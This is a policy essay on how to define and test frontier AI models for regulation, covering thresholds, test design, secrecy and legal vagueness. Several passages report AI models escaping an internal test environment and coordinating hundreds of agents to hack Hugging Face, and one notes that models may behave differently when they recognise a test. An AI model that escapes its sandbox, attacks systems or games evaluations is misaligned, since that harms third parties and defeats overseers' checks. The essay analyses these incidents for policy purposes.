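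Leaving out open-weight models is harder to justify. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a review before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that the framework could include open-weight models later. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the government is handling the use of Chinese models separately, and the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek have little reason to seek its approval.

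### Is it really voluntary?

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law. Within ninety minutes, the public had lost access worldwide to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. This account comes from *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit in which the non-profit Protect Democracy seeks the framework's release. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The administration finished the framework later that summer, so officials had restricted two models before they had settled which models were covered.

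Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this episode made the programme voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress is left-leaning, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The order's text supports calling the programme voluntary, but the events of June suggest that a leading laboratory would be unwise to rely on that.

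The pressure makes the secrecy a bigger problem. Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or what its thresholds were. People familiar with a White House meeting told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the questions outsiders could not answer. In September, the government agreed to a deal with Protect Democracy over the group's lawsuit but then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

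The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on published questions, and foreign governments could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. But the government could still describe the kinds of attack it tests for and how often a model has to succeed, while keeping the practice networks classified. Protect Democracy is asking for less than that. Its lawsuit seeks the framework's procedures, terms and participants, but not the tests or thresholds.

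### How far behind is still the frontier?

A relative test compares a model with existing ones, so it doesn't need a list of dangerous tasks. When the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, launched in 2023, it defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Read strictly, this excludes a model that only equals the best existing one. The Center for American Progress uses a slightly wider definition, which includes models that "match or exceed" today's most advanced.

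*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, goes much further by including general-purpose models whose performance is "no more than a year behind" the state of the art. To apply this, a regulator would check when the leading model first reached a given model's current score. If a new model scores 70 in December and the leader first reached 70 in September, the new model is three months behind.

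Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, made this kind of estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On 3 December, he put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

On any given day, the Frontier Model Forum's original wording covers perhaps one developer, the one with the newest record. The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. The one-year rule adds at least Moonshot and Amazon, bringing the total to at least five. If the other frontier developers the think tank lists (Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and DeepSeek) are also less than a year behind, the total is nine. A four-month limit would add Moonshot but not Amazon, so coverage depends largely on the number of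 months chosen.

The one-year rule could reach many more firms through open-weight models. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and fine-tunes it has a model roughly three months behind the frontier. If every modifier counts as a developer, a hospital that adapted Kimi to draft patient notes would count as a frontier AI developer. A capability test offers a good way to limit this, because a regulator can test a model before and after the change. The modifier has plainly added a risk that the law should address if the original succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time and the modified version 60%, but not if both succeed 20% of the time. The EU's one-third rule for modifiers can't distinguish between these cases.

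The gap also depends on the test. Raschka used general benchmark scores, whereas Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months was for hacking skills. Some of the difference may come from new models released between the two estimates, but a company could still be within a four-month limit on one test and outside it on another.

A one-year gap also doesn't always mean the same difference in ability. Suppose the leading model's score rises from 40 to 80 in a year. A model that scores 41 is then less than a year behind, although its score is only about half the leader's. If the leader had risen from 76 to 80 instead, a model would have to score above 76 to be less than a year behind. Fast progress therefore widens the class to include much weaker models, which may be harmless. As with a relative compute threshold, a dangerous model also drops out of the class when the leading models improve,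 even though it is no safer than before. Relative tests suit an audit scheme for leading companies better than a law about a particular danger.

### Traits written into a bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits meant to show that superintelligence is getting close. Because the traits would be in the statute, an agency couldn't quietly weaken them, and voters could read what Congress had banned.

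The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A list of traits could have that effect. Suppose a law listed the ability to find and exploit security holes without human help (an invented example, not the bill's wording). The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, after getting out of an internal test environment, would clearly have this trait. According to the METR investigation that Protect Democracy cites, about 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board and some 700 took part in the attack. Many security tools that companies use to find holes in their own software would also have the trait, to a lesser degree.

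Supporters could reply that a precursor is supposed to appear early, and that it is reasonable to ban a system that attacks another company during a test. That is fair for such systems, but it doesn't justify banning milder cases. A trait list treats each ability as either present or absent, when most abilities come in degrees. A ban that mistakenly covered harmless tools would take useful products away from people.

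Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Recursive self-improvement also comes in degrees. A model might suggest a correction to a researcher's training code, run experiments that the researcher designed, choose the experiments itself, or train its successor with nobody checking. Almost everyone would call the last recursive self-improvement, and hardly anyone would call the first that. Legislators could draw a clearer line by regulating the activity instead of the capability, for example by forbidding a company to train a model unless a named person has approved each major change to the training method. An inspector could check the company's records for these approvals without having to judge what the AI can do.

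Traits such as the ability to act for hours without supervision can also come from the software around a model. A small firm building such software could add a listed trait to a model that had passed all the laboratory's tests. Regulators using a trait list would then have to specify whether the firm or the laboratory had made the banned system.

### What a score depends on

Even a precisely worded capability threshold needs precise test conditions, including the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95^n. This is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. If the law covers models with at least a 50% chance of getting in, it covers this model when the test allows fourteen attempts but not when it allows thirteen.

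For hacking, it is realistic to allow a model many attempts, since an attacker only has to get in once and will know when it has happened. A regulator could therefore fix a budget instead of a number of attempts. At $20 an attempt, $200 buys ten. If the price then halves, the same budget buys twenty, and the model's chance of success rises from 40% to 64%. The model now crosses the bar, even though its parameters haven't changed. This is the right result, because the model has become more useful to attackers, but its developer could have new legal duties for a model it finished a year earlier.

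The prompts and tools used in testing also affect a model's score, so a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to put little effort into testing. The law should require testers to try as hard as a capable attacker would, and to record what they tried.

Short tests are also unreliable for models near the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a model that would succeed at 45% of tasks in the long run has almost a one in five chance of reaching it on a test with 100 tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the chance is less than one in a thousand. But realistic hacking tasks are expensive to build, and a regulator may have only a few dozen. It could retest any model that scores close to the threshold before deciding.

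Hacking is one of the easier dangers to measure, because testers can see whether a break-in worked. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the EU's code of practice also counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and harmful manipulation as systemic risks. Testers can't responsibly try to make a working bioweapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes such as questions about laboratory methods. A high score suggests danger, but a user would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon.

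A relative test can also stop working as models improve. If every new model scores above 95% on a benchmark, the remaining differences may be luck, and the test can no longer rank the models. A fixed threshold still works in that case. If fifty models can all break into a hospital's network, a law against that danger should cover all fifty, even if this creates more work than the regulator expected. The threshold has to change only if defences improve so much that passing the old test no longer shows a model is dangerous.

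Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

### Results that come too late

A model's final test results are available only after training. Developers could estimate its abilities earlier by testing partly trained versions or forecasting from smaller models, though abilities that improve in jumps are hard to forecast.

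Reviews under the federal framework come especially late. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to public release. Testing these versions gives more accurate results, because earlier ones can be much weaker, but it misses the months when a company is already using the model internally. In an analysis cited by the Daily Signal, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by OpenAI's models from 9 to 13 July. Those models were still in internal testing, so a review just before release would have come too late.

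A voluntary scheme also lets developers choose which models to submit. A company can submit its flagship model and not disclose a smaller one that is nearly as good at hacking. It can also avoid finding out how well a model hacks by never testing it. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone with enough computing power can download and test them without the developer's permission. The federal framework leaves out open-weight models, even though they are the ones the government could most easily check for itself.

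### Who should run the tests

Independent testers would remove some of these incentives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the federal standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but an auditor whom a company chooses and pays is less clearly independent.

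Outside testers still need a rule for which models to test. The rule can be based on training compute, which Heim and Koessler suggested using as a first filter. A developer would then know from its training plans whether its model would be tested, and couldn't avoid the test by choosing not to examine what the model can do.

A filter also makes the results more reliable. In this invented example, the test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

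| Group | Models | Dangerous | Dangerous and flagged | Harmless but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the compute line | 100 | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Below the compute line | 2,000 | 4 | about 4 | about 100 |

Of the 22 models flagged above the line, 18 are dangerous, compared with only about one in 26 of those flagged below it. Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when nearly all the models tested are harmless. Testing all 2,000 small models would be expensive and would needlessly burden about 100 developers, but not testing them would miss four dangerous models.

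Officials could find some of those four through expert designation. They would order a test of a model below the line if they had specific evidence about it, such as a user's report or a surprising result on a public benchmark, much as the EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission. Experts can also weigh factors a score leaves out, such as how many people have the model. But designation is slow and developers can't predict it, so it works best as a supplement to a published rule. Officials would probably also need the power to compel access to closed models, which the executive order doesn't give them.

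### How flexible can a legal definition be?

Good capability tests have to change as models change, but American law limits how vaguely a legislature can define a duty. Courts can strike down a law if people of ordinary intelligence can't tell what it requires, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. They are stricter about criminal penalties than about business regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that companies can be expected to read the relevant law before they act, and can sometimes ask the regulator what it means. A civil duty to report on "state-of-the-art" models would have a decent chance of surviving a vagueness challenge, but a law that imposed prison terms for building a system with a loosely defined trait would be much more likely to be struck down.

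A secret threshold can also be hard to enforce. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the government generally can't penalise someone under a rule it should have published but didn't, unless that person had actual and timely notice of it. The federal framework can avoid this problem as long as joining is voluntary. If Congress made it compulsory and kept the threshold classified, the safest approach would be to start a developer's duties only once officials had told it that its model was covered. The developer would still struggle to challenge a test it had never seen, so Protect Democracy's complaint that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify" would continue to have force.

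Congress can leave the details to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a standard that dates from 1928. The Supreme Court has almost always found this standard met, most recently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress should also grant the power explicitly. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but they recognise that a statute can expressly ask an agency to define a term. An AI agency with that authority would be in a much stronger position than the Federal Reserve was when it tried to broaden the definition of a bank.

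Congress would take a bigger risk if it adopted the Frontier Model Forum's definition, including any later changes the Forum made to it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. Letting the largest AI companies decide which of their competitors count as frontier developers would raise the same objection.

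The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to assign the definition to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The office would consult the private sector, develop a "dynamic definition" based on the capabilities that matter for each risk, and set up a process for updating it regularly. Models with identical capabilities would then not fall under different rules only because one took more compute to train. Responsibility for the definition would also move from an intelligence agency to a civilian one that could explain it in public. A good federal definition could also influence California without overriding its law. The state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature and must align them with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes.

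The consultation is the weak point, because the companies that know most about testing frontier models are the ones the definition would cover, and each would prefer tests that make its own models look safe and its rivals' look unsafe. The office would therefore need outside experts and enough computing power to run its own tests. Congress could also list the dangers in the statute and let the office choose only the tasks and passing scores. The office could then respond to a new hacking technique within months, but it couldn't remove hacking from the list.
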